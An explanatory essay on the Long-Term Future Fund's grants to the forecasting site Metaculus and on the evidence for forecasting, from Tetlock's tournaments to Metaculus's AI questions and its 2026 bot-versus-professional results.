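# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to Metaculus and the case for funding forecasting

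## What did the fund pay for, and on what terms?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes charitable grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It is part of EA Funds, which pools money from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In its April 2019 round, the LTFF gave $70,000 to Metaculus, a website where the public can put probabilities on future events. The money went to Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who had co-founded the site. The LTFF made a second grant of $65,000 in April 2020.

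In a public Q&A in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund said it focused mainly on global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics. In 2019 it had five volunteer managers, who recommended grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then ran EA Funds, made the final decision on each payment. The managers saw forecasting as a way for many people to work together on questions about the long-term future.

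### How a Metaculus question works

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people make predictions and the site scores them once the outcome is known. Someone who wants to ask whether astronauts will land on the Moon before 2030 first has to specify what counts as a landing, exactly when the period ends, and which source decides the answer, perhaps NASA. Much of the difficulty of forecasting lies in writing a precise question, because if the wording is loose, two people who agree about what is likely to happen can still enter different forecasts.

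When the question opens, anyone with an account can enter a probability, revise it as news comes in, and argue in the comments. If the answer is a date or a quantity, forecasters enter a probability distribution, spreading 100% over the range of possible answers. Metaculus forecasters don't buy or sell anything, unlike people in a prediction market, who trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, with the price serving as the probability.

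Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into an aggregate forecast. The basic version is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If five people enter 55%, 70%, 80%, 82% and 97% on the same day, the median is 80%, and changing the 97% forecast to 99% would not affect it.

To resolve a question, someone at Metaculus rules on what happened, under the criteria written when the question opened, and the site then scores the forecasts. The easiest measure to follow is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

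Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes the chance is 80% and enters 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they enter 95% to look bold, their expected score worsens to about 0.18. Metaculus awards its points under logarithmic rules, which also reward honest forecasts and penalize confident mistakes more heavily.

Calibration, which is separate from the score on any one question, is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Good calibration is useful but not enough. If half the events on a site come true, a user who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely.

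### The 2019 round

According to the Long-Term Future Fund's public report on the round, *April 2019* (2019), the fund took applications for about a month, then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two more weeks. It received about 100 applications. The managers recommended 23 grants, of which the fund paid 21 and private donors funded the other two. The fund's 21 grants totaled $875,150, so the donation equaled more than four-fifths of what the round paid out. The report gives a payout date of 21 March 2019, although its title says April. The grants may not have been paid on that date, since the forum version of the report was posted while the recommendations were still awaiting CEA's checks.

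Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up the Metaculus grant, described the selection process in comments on that forum version, Long-Term Future Fund (2019). First, the managers and two advisers could each score every application from −5 to +5 in a spreadsheet. The managers then held video calls about each application that at least one person thought was a good idea, spoke to some applicants, contacted referees, and changed their votes as they learned more. Almost every application they selected had at least two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3.

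Some managers were unhappy with this because adding up votes tends to favour proposals that everyone finds vaguely good and can reject one that a single person finds excellent. That is a problem for hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures.

In the second half of the review, the managers tried a budget in which each of them proposed how to spend 15% of the available money and how to spend 45%. Grants on a manager's 15% list went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The group then added up the 45% proposals until the money ran out. With five managers, the discretionary lists could have taken three-quarters of the available money.

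The two procedures produced nearly the same list of grants. The budget method added one grant and removed another, and the fund used that list. The agreement is weaker evidence of a sound choice than it looks, because the same five people had already discussed the applications before trying the second method.

The fund's managers had little time to assess applications. Habryka estimated that the board's existing work on the round took about 80 hours. He thought that properly assessing an applicant nobody on the board knew would take at least five more hours and often ten, or another 250 to 500 hours across the whole pool. The managers had other jobs and did not have time for this, and he admitted that the shortage probably tilted the grants towards people they had already come across. The Long-Term Future Fund later described a different process, in which one principal investigator takes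 charge of assessing each application.

Metaculus's $70,000 was 8% of the round. Two other grants went to forecasting platforms. Ozzie Gooen, a programmer who had earlier built a spreadsheet for calculating with probabilities, received $70,000 for his forecasting application, Foretold, and related tools. Jacob Lagerros, whom the report lists as "Jacob L.", received $27,000 for a private platform that would give AI safety and policy researchers access to very good forecasters. Together, the three grants were 19% of the round.

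Some commenters worried that the fund was paying for the same thing several times. The projects overlapped, but they were also working together. Metaculus was helping Lagerros and a colleague, Ben Goldhaber, set up a private copy of its site for questions about AI.

### What Metaculus asked for

Aguirre asked for $150,000. The application described Metaculus as a working site with about 10,000 registered users, who had made more than 120,000 predictions on over 1,000 questions, or roughly 12 predictions per user and 120 per question. These figures measure activity; the excerpts the fund published contain no figures for accuracy and no example of a decision that a Metaculus forecast had changed.

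The application's short-term goal was for Metaculus to serve people in science, technology and especially EA who already wanted good predictions or wanted to practise making them. The medium-term goal was to help individuals and groups make better decisions by giving them well-calibrated predictions. The long-term goal was a widespread culture in which people make accurate predictions and are accountable for them.

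The money was to pay for two expansions of Metaculus. One was a set of tools for users to interact: private messages and notifications, private groups, and a way to follow other people's predictions so that small teams could form around a question. The other was incentives for sharing information. A forecaster who finds something useful may have little reason to tell the others, though sharing it improves the aggregate forecast a good deal.

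The other, more ambitious expansion Metaculus wanted was a network of linked questions. A simple link might only alert users to revisit question Y when the probability of X changed a lot. A stronger link would represent a logical relation, for instance that Y can happen only if X happens.

A computer can work out the consequences of such relations. If Y requires X, then the probability of Y equals the probability of X multiplied by the probability of Y given X. If forecasters put X at 60% and think Y has an even chance once X has happened, Y should be at 30%. If bad news then lowers X to 20%, Y should fall to 10%, even if nobody has visited the page for Y in weeks. The application described a large model of this kind, built by the users and partly inferred from their behaviour, in which news about one event would update the forecasts for all related events. The later reviews of the grant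 are the place to check whether Metaculus built any of this.

### Why the fund gave less than half

The fund generally had the manager keenest on a grant write the explanation for it, so the doubts about Metaculus come from its strongest supporter on the board. Despite his doubts, Habryka thought the site had provided a valuable service for several years, both by forecasting important events and by letting people train and demonstrate their forecasting skill. He also praised the team for helping organizations that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

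His main worry was that nobody worked on Metaculus full time. He argued that projects like this go much better with one "core champion" who can commit to them fully, and Aguirre did not seem able to do that. He expected the site to struggle without such a person or a dedicated team.

He was also concerned about competition from the Good Judgment Project, which grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. It overlapped with Metaculus and had far more money and people. He conceded that he did not know Aguirre well and had not investigated the team thoroughly, so he had limited confidence in his assessment. He therefore did not recommend the full $150,000, and the fund gave 47% of it.

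Habryka said he could imagine changing his mind and strongly recommending full funding if Metaculus found a new champion who seemed competent. He hoped the $70,000 would help Metaculus do this by paying for a hire, ideally someone who could also program or design interfaces.

Gooen asked for $70,000 to hire a software engineer and received all of it, although Foretold was still in early testing and Metaculus already had 10,000 users. Habryka had often dealt with Gooen in person and trusted his judgment in this field. The amounts seem to have depended at least as much on Habryka's confidence in the people as on how developed their websites were. That is a defensible way for a small fund with little time to choose, though it favours applicants the managers happen to know.

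The terms were loose, and Habryka wrote that his hopes for how grantees would spend the money were in no way restrictions. Grantees only had to spend it on the project in their application and follow CEA's legal conditions. He repeated in the Metaculus entry that the team should use the money "as best they see fit". This leaves some doubt about what the grant was for, because Aguirre had applied to build features, while Habryka mainly wanted a leader for the project. Judging by Gooen's request, $70,000 would pay for about one engineer, so Metaculus was unlikely to manage both on this grant alone.

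One commenter on the forum objected that the fund was giving money to Metaculus, a company, instead of buying a share in it. Another replied that a way to invest would be good to have but would take a lot of work to set up, and that only about one applicant a year would need it. Habryka, answering a similar question about Gooen's project, said that ownership looked legally difficult and that he did not know whether the rules for charities allowed it. The objection has some force, because the fund would have had no claim on the profits if Metaculus had become profitable. But the fund was buying a public service, and an investor with a stake might have pressed the company towards paying customers and away from questions about distant risks.

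The fund also did not plan to check results routinely. Habryka said that following up with every grantee would take more time than the managers had. He intended to examine past grants when the same people applied again, because a funding decision would then depend on what he found.

### The 2020 renewal

Metaculus applied again the following year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists $65,000 for Aguirre, this time for making Metaculus useful and available to EA and other organizations. In the entry, Habryka quoted his reservations from the year before at length and then revisited them.

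As far as Habryka knew, Metaculus now had the leader it had lacked in Tamay Besiroglu, who was working on it full time as its champion. Habryka did not say whether the 2019 grant had paid for the post, so we can't assume the grant led to the appointment.

He now saw significant advantages in Metaculus over its competitor, the Good Judgment Project. Metaculus let people enter full distributions instead of single probabilities. He also thought its team for choosing and editing questions was much better at producing forecasts that mattered to him and, he guessed, to others working on global catastrophic risk. He did not address the gap in money and staff that had worried him in 2019. He had known little about the project then, but had since thought about it a lot more and used the site more himself.

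Habryka had said in advance what would change his mind, and he did change it, though on slight evidence. He reported his own experience as a user, without counting active forecasters or testing how accurate the forecasts had been. He was also cutting back his time on the fund, and he warned that his explanations in this round were less detailed than before. The entry omits the amount Metaculus requested in 2020. The two grants totaled $135,000, which was $15,000 less than Aguirre had originally requested.

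## Why would a forecasting website matter for the long-term future?

Habryka made his general case for forecasting platforms in the Long-Term Future Fund's entry on Gooen's grant. The Metaculus entry refers readers there because he had not had time to write out his views in full.

Habryka thought that people trying to improve the long-term future are confused about what counts as progress and which specific problems need solving, although they can already see many technical and conceptual problems ahead. He thought they needed a way for many people to work on a problem together and record their progress. He believed online tools for this could still be improved easily, which is also why he had chosen to work on the discussion sites LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. He argued that forecasting platforms had already shown promise, citing Tetlock's research and older work on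 prediction markets by the economist Robin Hanson.

Most of this would support a better wiki or discussion forum just as well, but a forecasting site also scores people's predictions. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that someone who says an event "might happen" could mean anything from 10% to 90%, and if it doesn't happen they can say that it nearly did, or that it still will. A probability with a deadline leaves less room for such ambiguity and excuses. That is why it mattered to Habryka that people could train and demonstrate their skill on Metaculus. An organization working on existential risk could choose its advisers by their track record instead of their reputation.

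The argument has a gap, though, because a site can only score forecasts on precise questions, and Habryka started from the view that people don't yet know which precise questions to ask. Forecasters can estimate how likely an event is, but someone still has to work out that it matters.

### What the tournaments measured

Habryka wrote that Tetlock had shown a "simple prediction platform" could outperform institutions "like the CIA". The work he had in mind began as a contest run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five teams of researchers recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast about 100 questions a year, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Each team submitted its combined forecasts daily, and an independent evaluator scored them.

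The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. Tetlock and Mellers reported that its best method beat the other teams by 40% and the plain average of a control group by 60%. Members of the control group worked alone and without training. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, gives the margin over the benchmark group as about 70%. AI Impacts writes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that Tetlock seems to use such percentages to mean reductions in Brier score. A 60% improvement would then cut an average score of 0.20 to 0.08.

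The winning platform combined several methods, which the project tested by randomly assigning forecasters to different conditions. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets each added roughly 10%. The biggest gain, a further 35% over an unweighted average, came from the statistics used to combine the forecasts. The algorithm gave more weight to people who had been accurate before, then moved the result further from 50%. If several people with different evidence each arrive at 70%, their combined evidence may justify 90%.

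The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters each year, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Their accuracy held up the following year, though skeptics had attributed it to luck and expected it to fall. This is good evidence that forecasting skill is real and lasts, at least on questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence for Metaculus, because its basic median used neither the training nor the elite teams.

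### Did the forecasters beat the intelligence agencies?

None of those margins compares the volunteers with intelligence analysts. The popular claim that they did about 30% better than analysts with access to secret information comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. A later study by IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's best method with an internal prediction market where intelligence staff traded for points on a classified network. On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the market's.

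Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research re-examined this result in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). They argued that it compared two ways of combining forecasts as much as two groups of people. The analysts' forecasts came from a market with little trading, while the project's came from polls combined by its best algorithm. Goldstein and colleagues picked that algorithm after seeing the results, but several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it, so the choice probably made little difference. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

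Leech and Yagudin also had to correct their review. They had described the winners as superforecasters until a commenter pointed out that the pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two managers at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, accepted this. In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, they say that nobody has data comparing superforecasters directly with the analysts' market, and that imprecise wording on their company's website had added to the confusion.

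It is also unclear whether the analysts were using their expertise. Another commenter noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the ruble, perhaps as a break from work.

A different comparison gives Habryka's claim more support. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the same internal market with the agencies' written reports and found that the market was more accurate. But the reports used phrases such as "it is likely that", so readers had to convert them into probabilities. Critics replied that the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on how good those readers were at forecasting.

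Tetlock's work therefore supports a narrower claim than Habryka's. A well-staffed platform with a sophisticated algorithm beat a market of intelligence analysts, probably in part because of the algorithm. That is still encouraging for a site like Metaculus, which polls its users instead of running a market and can improve how it combines their forecasts without recruiting anyone new.

Hanson contributed more of a mechanism than a track record. In a market with few traders, someone with useful information may have nobody to trade with. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson set out in a 2007 paper, an automated trader always offers a price. Anyone who moves the probability of an event from *p* to *r* receives *b* × ln(*r*/*p*) if it happens and *b* × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, where *b* sets the size of the stakes. Moving a price from 50% to 80% earns 0.47*b* if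 the event happens and loses 0.92*b* if it doesn't. People profit only by improving on the last forecast, and on a yes-or-no question that opens at 50% the sponsor can't lose more than 0.69*b*. The analysts' market used this rule and still fell behind the best polls.

Newer evidence has weakened the idea that good generalists beat experts. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. After 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual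 forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

### From months to decades

The fund cares about what happens over decades, but most Good Judgment Project forecasts were about events one to six months away. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he could learn little from past forecasting exercises.

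Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or millions. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and hardly anyone had planned to check the answers. It was also hard to tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make, because there was no simple baseline to compare it with.

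Muehlhauser found one hopeful sign in an unpublished Good Judgment Project report. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome, but superforecasters were well above chance and roughly as accurate as they were at 125 days. He thought this was at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods.

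Commenters in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a forum discussion of his essay, were less sure. One, a former prediction-market trader, pointed out that the shape of such a curve depends on the questions, which can be as easy as whether the Sun will exist in ten years or as unpredictable as a coin flip.

Another commenter noticed that many questions get easier as their deadline approaches, even if the forecaster learns nothing more about the subject. Suppose an earthquake has a 0.2% chance of happening each day. A year before the deadline, the chance that none will happen by then is 0.998³⁶⁵, or 48%. If there are 30 days left and none has happened, the chance is 94%, so the forecaster can be much more confident.

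Better evidence came once the deadlines on some of Tetlock's old questions had passed. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change over the same periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better), and they also beat a formula that was given the actual rate of such changes. On borders, the two groups did about equally well, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092, and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

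So some long-range forecasting is possible. The study is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. They found that averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which supports using platforms that combine forecasts.

The forecasts of nuclear war are more awkward for the fund. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave it an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. People who dismiss the risk of a rare catastrophe look like the better forecasters until it happens. The researchers recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions, which Metaculus already uses, but no one could learn from its heavier penalty after human extinction.

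Metaculus's training and scoring would be useful to the fund, even if nobody can check a forecast for 2100, if people with good short-term records also deserved more trust about the long term. So far the evidence is against this. In the existential risk tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The Forecasting Research Institute then compared the participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. That comparison rests on only 38 questions, and more will resolve in 2030.

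Metaculus could still help with the long term by forecasting nearer events that affect it, such as the pace of a technology or the passage of a law, but even these questions are hard to word. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy stated most of its grant forecasts imprecisely because the factors that mattered most to a decision were nearly impossible or far too expensive to define precisely.

### Getting people to use it

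Habryka's biggest concern about forecasting tools was that people would not use them. A team at the software company Trike Apps had built PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions, and struggled to attract users. Habryka thought Guesstimate, Gooen's earlier probability spreadsheet, was innovative and very well made, but it too had few users, and companies showed little interest.

Gooen hoped Foretold would do better because he had already talked to several organizations that wanted to use it once it had certain features. He planned for it to handle full distributions and more than 1,000 open questions at once, and to judge its early progress by user activity and votes on LessWrong. But organizations don't always use a product after promising to do so once it has more features, and Guesstimate had shown that good engineering was not enough.

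Habryka expected many such projects to fail and did not want funders to read too much into low user numbers. His counterexample was the Good Judgment Project, which always seemed to have plenty of forecasters, but it had government money and gave participants gift cards. According to the government's case study, four of the five teams in the contest had trouble recruiting and keeping enough people. By this standard, Metaculus had done well to reach 10,000 registered users by 2019 without a full-time leader.

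Finding forecasters is probably less of a problem now, because software can make forecasts too. Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting bots with a team of professionals. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview on the EA Forum, the professionals were still ahead of the individual bots when it was written.

Finding readers may be harder. The intelligence agencies' prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of 44 each, compared with 12 per registered user on Metaculus in 2019. But one person familiar with the market estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it, and its funding ran out in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about why it was so little used. Sixty percent mentioned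 bureaucratic politics, including analysts' lack of career incentives to use the market, and 56% said that decision-makers were not interested in numerical probabilities. Nearly half thought people did not realize how accurate the forecasts were.

Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use. Most of the interviewees had links to forecasting projects, so they may have been inclined to blame the readers rather than the tool. Still, Habryka had described the challenge as making a product good enough that people would use it, and almost nobody cited the agencies' product even though thousands of their own staff used it.

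## What has Metaculus asked about AI, and how good were the answers?

The copy of Metaculus that Lagerros and Goldhaber were setting up in 2019 became ai.metaculus.com, a separate site for questions about AI. Several of its early questions were about how much computing goes into training the largest AI systems. OpenAI had pointed out in 2018 that the amount was growing about tenfold a year, and forecasters wanted to know whether that growth would last. One question was whether, by 2024, there would be a two-year period in which the largest training run did not double in size. Two companion questions used thresholds of eightfold and 32-fold growth instead.

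At an online workshop on these questions, the forecasters started by discussing definitions. One recent system had trained for ten months, so the organizers dated each training run by the first public announcement. They counted only the operations used to train the final system, leaving out earlier experiments to choose its design. They also counted every operation equally, however many digits of precision it used. This was convenient, but chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, so a company could raise its total partly by switching number formats.

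The bigger problem was that companies often don't publish the figure. When they didn't, the organizers could accept a rough estimate, wait for more information, or declare the result ambiguous. The site even had questions about how much computing had gone into two systems that already existed, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar and OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

One forecaster at the workshop expected both hardware performance per dollar and spending on the largest projects to double each year. That gives fourfold growth a year, or sixteenfold over two years, which is between eightfold and 32-fold. The forecaster therefore gave a 40% chance that some two-year stretch would fall short of eightfold growth, and a 60% chance that one would fall short of 32-fold. Others went as high as 90% for the 32-fold threshold. They could check only five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018,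 and only one or two of those had shown growth that fast.

### Definitions and judges

Lagerros and Goldhaber wrote an AI Forecasting Dictionary with the site's users, so that each new question would not need its own definitions. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, paid for it. Goldhaber and a forum user called Terraform posted a series on the EA Forum, *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, which also includes a database of 76 AI questions with detailed rules for resolving them.

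Defining a forecast's terms clearly doesn't help if nobody runs the experiment that would settle it. Suppose someone in 2000 had predicted that by 2020 a program could become superhuman at the board game Othello just by playing itself. The methods behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go this way, could very plausibly have done it. But if nobody built the Othello program, a strict judge would have to rule the prediction wrong. Whether the forecast is judged correct then depends on what researchers choose to build as well as what they are able to build.

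The project's solution was a council of volunteer AI researchers who would judge what would have happened if someone had tried. This lets people ask more interesting questions, but it also means forecasters are partly predicting the judges' opinions.

Metaculus ran simpler versions of the computing questions on its main site. In one, *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), 68 forecasters gave a 70% chance that a training run would reach about 6 × 10²³ operations by the end of 2019. Metaculus ruled that none did. One such miss is little evidence of poor forecasting, since three in ten events given a 70% chance should not happen.

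Forecasters did better on the Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021). A petaFLOPS-day is the amount of computation done in a day at a quadrillion operations per second. For one of the question's dates, Metaculus lists a median forecast of 16,980 and a final result of 13,500, so the median was about 26% too high. But the forecasters were not very certain, as the middle half of their distribution ran from 7,718 to 37,330, almost a factor of five.

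### The Forecasting AI Progress tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. They became a public tournament with $50,000 in prizes, which opened on 9 December 2020 and was listed to end on 1 May 2023. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) promised a "highly accurate map of the future of AI". Its advisers included researchers from OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

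The tournament had three rounds of about 30 questions each, covering the short, medium and long term, with prizes of $7,000, $9,000 and $7,500. Another $20,000 went to the best forecasters across all three rounds and $6,500 to the best essays on the long-term future of AI. The top five entrants in each category shared the money.

Most of the questions fell into four groups: the best scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems; computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics chip; the number of papers that researchers would post in some branch of machine learning; and economic figures, such as the market value of certain technology companies. Anyone can look these numbers up, so the tournament avoided many of the arguments that the workshop had struggled with. But a number that is easy to look up may not reveal much about AI.

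The longest-range questions had a different weakness, because they would resolve only after Metaculus had paid out the prizes and so couldn't affect anyone's ranking. Metaculus told entrants that these questions might be the most important and required anyone who wanted a prize to answer them, but an entrant who cared only about the money could still have entered any number. The essay prize gave people some reason to think about the long term, since essays could draw on those forecasts, but it rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts.

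### How accurate were the forecasts?

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the questions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto compared Metaculus's own aggregate forecast at each question's close with the outcome.

To see whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated AI progress, Prieto looked at where the answer fell in each forecast distribution. If a forecast gave a 30% chance of a result below 50, and the result was 50, that question's value is 0.3. Over many questions, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are well calibrated. If they cluster towards 1, forecasters underestimated progress. He reversed the scale for measures on which a lower number means a better system.

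He found no sign of bias across the 69 questions taken together, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. They were also slightly too optimistic about the economic indicators, though that could be due to chance.

These results could mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto was wary of that reading. One of the computing measures was the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes have no graphics chips. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. The underestimate of benchmark progress is therefore the more useful result, but it comes from a period that mostly ended before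 or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, on which higher is better, unlike the Brier score. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. From that baseline, doubling the probability near the true answer raises the score by the same amount that halving it lowers the score.

The average score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all the resolved questions on Metaculus about dates and quantities. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" on these questions and did worse than usual despite the prize money. He suggested that the questions might be harder than average or might have attracted less careful forecasting. The score also depends on the width of the permitted range. If Metaculus doubled the range and nobody changed their forecast,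 the score would go up, because an even spread would put less probability near the correct answer. So some of the gap could come from how people set up the questions.

Prieto found no link between the score and the number of forecasts or forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, though, which he thought was probably already past the point where more would help. A larger Metaculus study had found that accuracy improved with the number of forecasters, but that may be because questions that stay open longer collect both more forecasters and more news.

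Accuracy also did not clearly fall as the gap between closing and resolution grew from under a year to about two years. This is encouraging for anyone who wants long-range forecasts, but the test was weak. Prieto's estimate of the change in score per unit of time had a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit was a day, the test could have missed a drop of 0.73 over a year, which is more than the average score. The test also left out the questions with the longest horizons, which were still open.

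The largest misses were on computing power, economic indicators, and benchmarks for text and images, with no obvious common cause. These were wide misses, not cases where a record fell the day before the deadline. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were also much too confident. The true value was more likely to be below the 10th percentile of their distribution than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have been below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as between the 10th and the 50th.

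Prieto also scored the answers that top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts gave to 34 resolved questions from ai.metaculus.com, dating from late 2019 and early 2020. On the 11 questions about dates or quantities, their average score was 1.766, two and a half times the tournament's. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, they beat chance, and there was very weak evidence that they were underconfident. These results don't establish that a chosen group beats an open contest, because 11 questions are very few and the tournament's questions were different.

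Prieto summarizes three earlier analyses, which reached roughly similar conclusions. One from July 2021 covered 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters leaned towards faster progress. Another, from March 2023, found that Metaculus had a worse Brier score on a sample of AI questions than on its questions in general. Metaculus replied with a study of all 152 AI questions that had resolved by then, 64 of them yes-or-no. It found that the site's AI forecasts were significantly better than chance and slightly better than the March analysis had reported, but still worse than the site's average.

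So up to 2023, Metaculus was of some use on AI, but weaker there than on most other subjects. Chance, meaning an even spread of probability, is also an easy standard to beat. Someone deciding whether to rely on the site would want to know whether its forecasts beat a simple extension of the existing trend, which is much harder.

### When will general AI arrive?

Metaculus's best-known AI questions ask for a date. Two of them opened in 2020, and each requires a single AI system to pass four tests. For "weakly general" AI, the tests are a conversation in which the system must convince judges it is a person, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns to interpret, the mathematics section of the SAT, and the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

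The other question sets a higher standard. The system must pass as human for two hours while judges try to expose it using text, images and audio. It must average at least 90% on exam questions across dozens of subjects and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

The model car is the most awkward requirement, because a system could do all the work of a software company and still fail by assembling the car incorrectly. A system might also pass all four tests but be unable to run a project for a month without help. People who quote the median date as a forecast of when AI will match human workers are therefore claiming more than the question's criteria support.

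In 2020, the median forecast for the harder question was around 50 years away. By the end of 2024, it had moved to about 2031. The change suggests that AI progress surprised forecasters, as it did on the tournament's benchmarks, because a forecaster who had expected this news in 2020 would have given an earlier date then. A large change isn't a mistake in itself, since forecasters ought to respond to news.

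Metaculus has a separate question on the date of transformative AI, which usually means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. In a copy from June 2026, the estimate was June 2039, from 174 forecasters. This is consistent with the 2031 estimate, because passing a set of tests and transforming the world economy are different events.

More detailed questions about such a future attract very few people. Eight people forecast on Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, which is about how much computing the largest training run will use before the world economy first grows by more than 30% in a year. Their estimate was 5.5 × 10³⁰ operations, in a range from 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹, the top of which is about 27 billion times the bottom. This is close to the kind of question the fund cared about, but the width of the range shows that the forecasters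 had very little idea of the answer.

### When the forecasters are AI systems

Metaculus now also uses its questions to test AI. In a series of contests it calls *FutureEval* (2026), formerly AI Benchmarking, bots forecast real events without human help. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all due to resolve within months.

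*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in each contest, where zero would be a tie.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scoring is logarithmic, so a score of −20 means that the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability than the professionals did to what actually happened. A score of −0.26 means they assigned about a quarter of 1% less.

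The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. The small gap and high p-value imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team could still have a moderate lead. The fall in the gap from 20 points is much too large to be noise.

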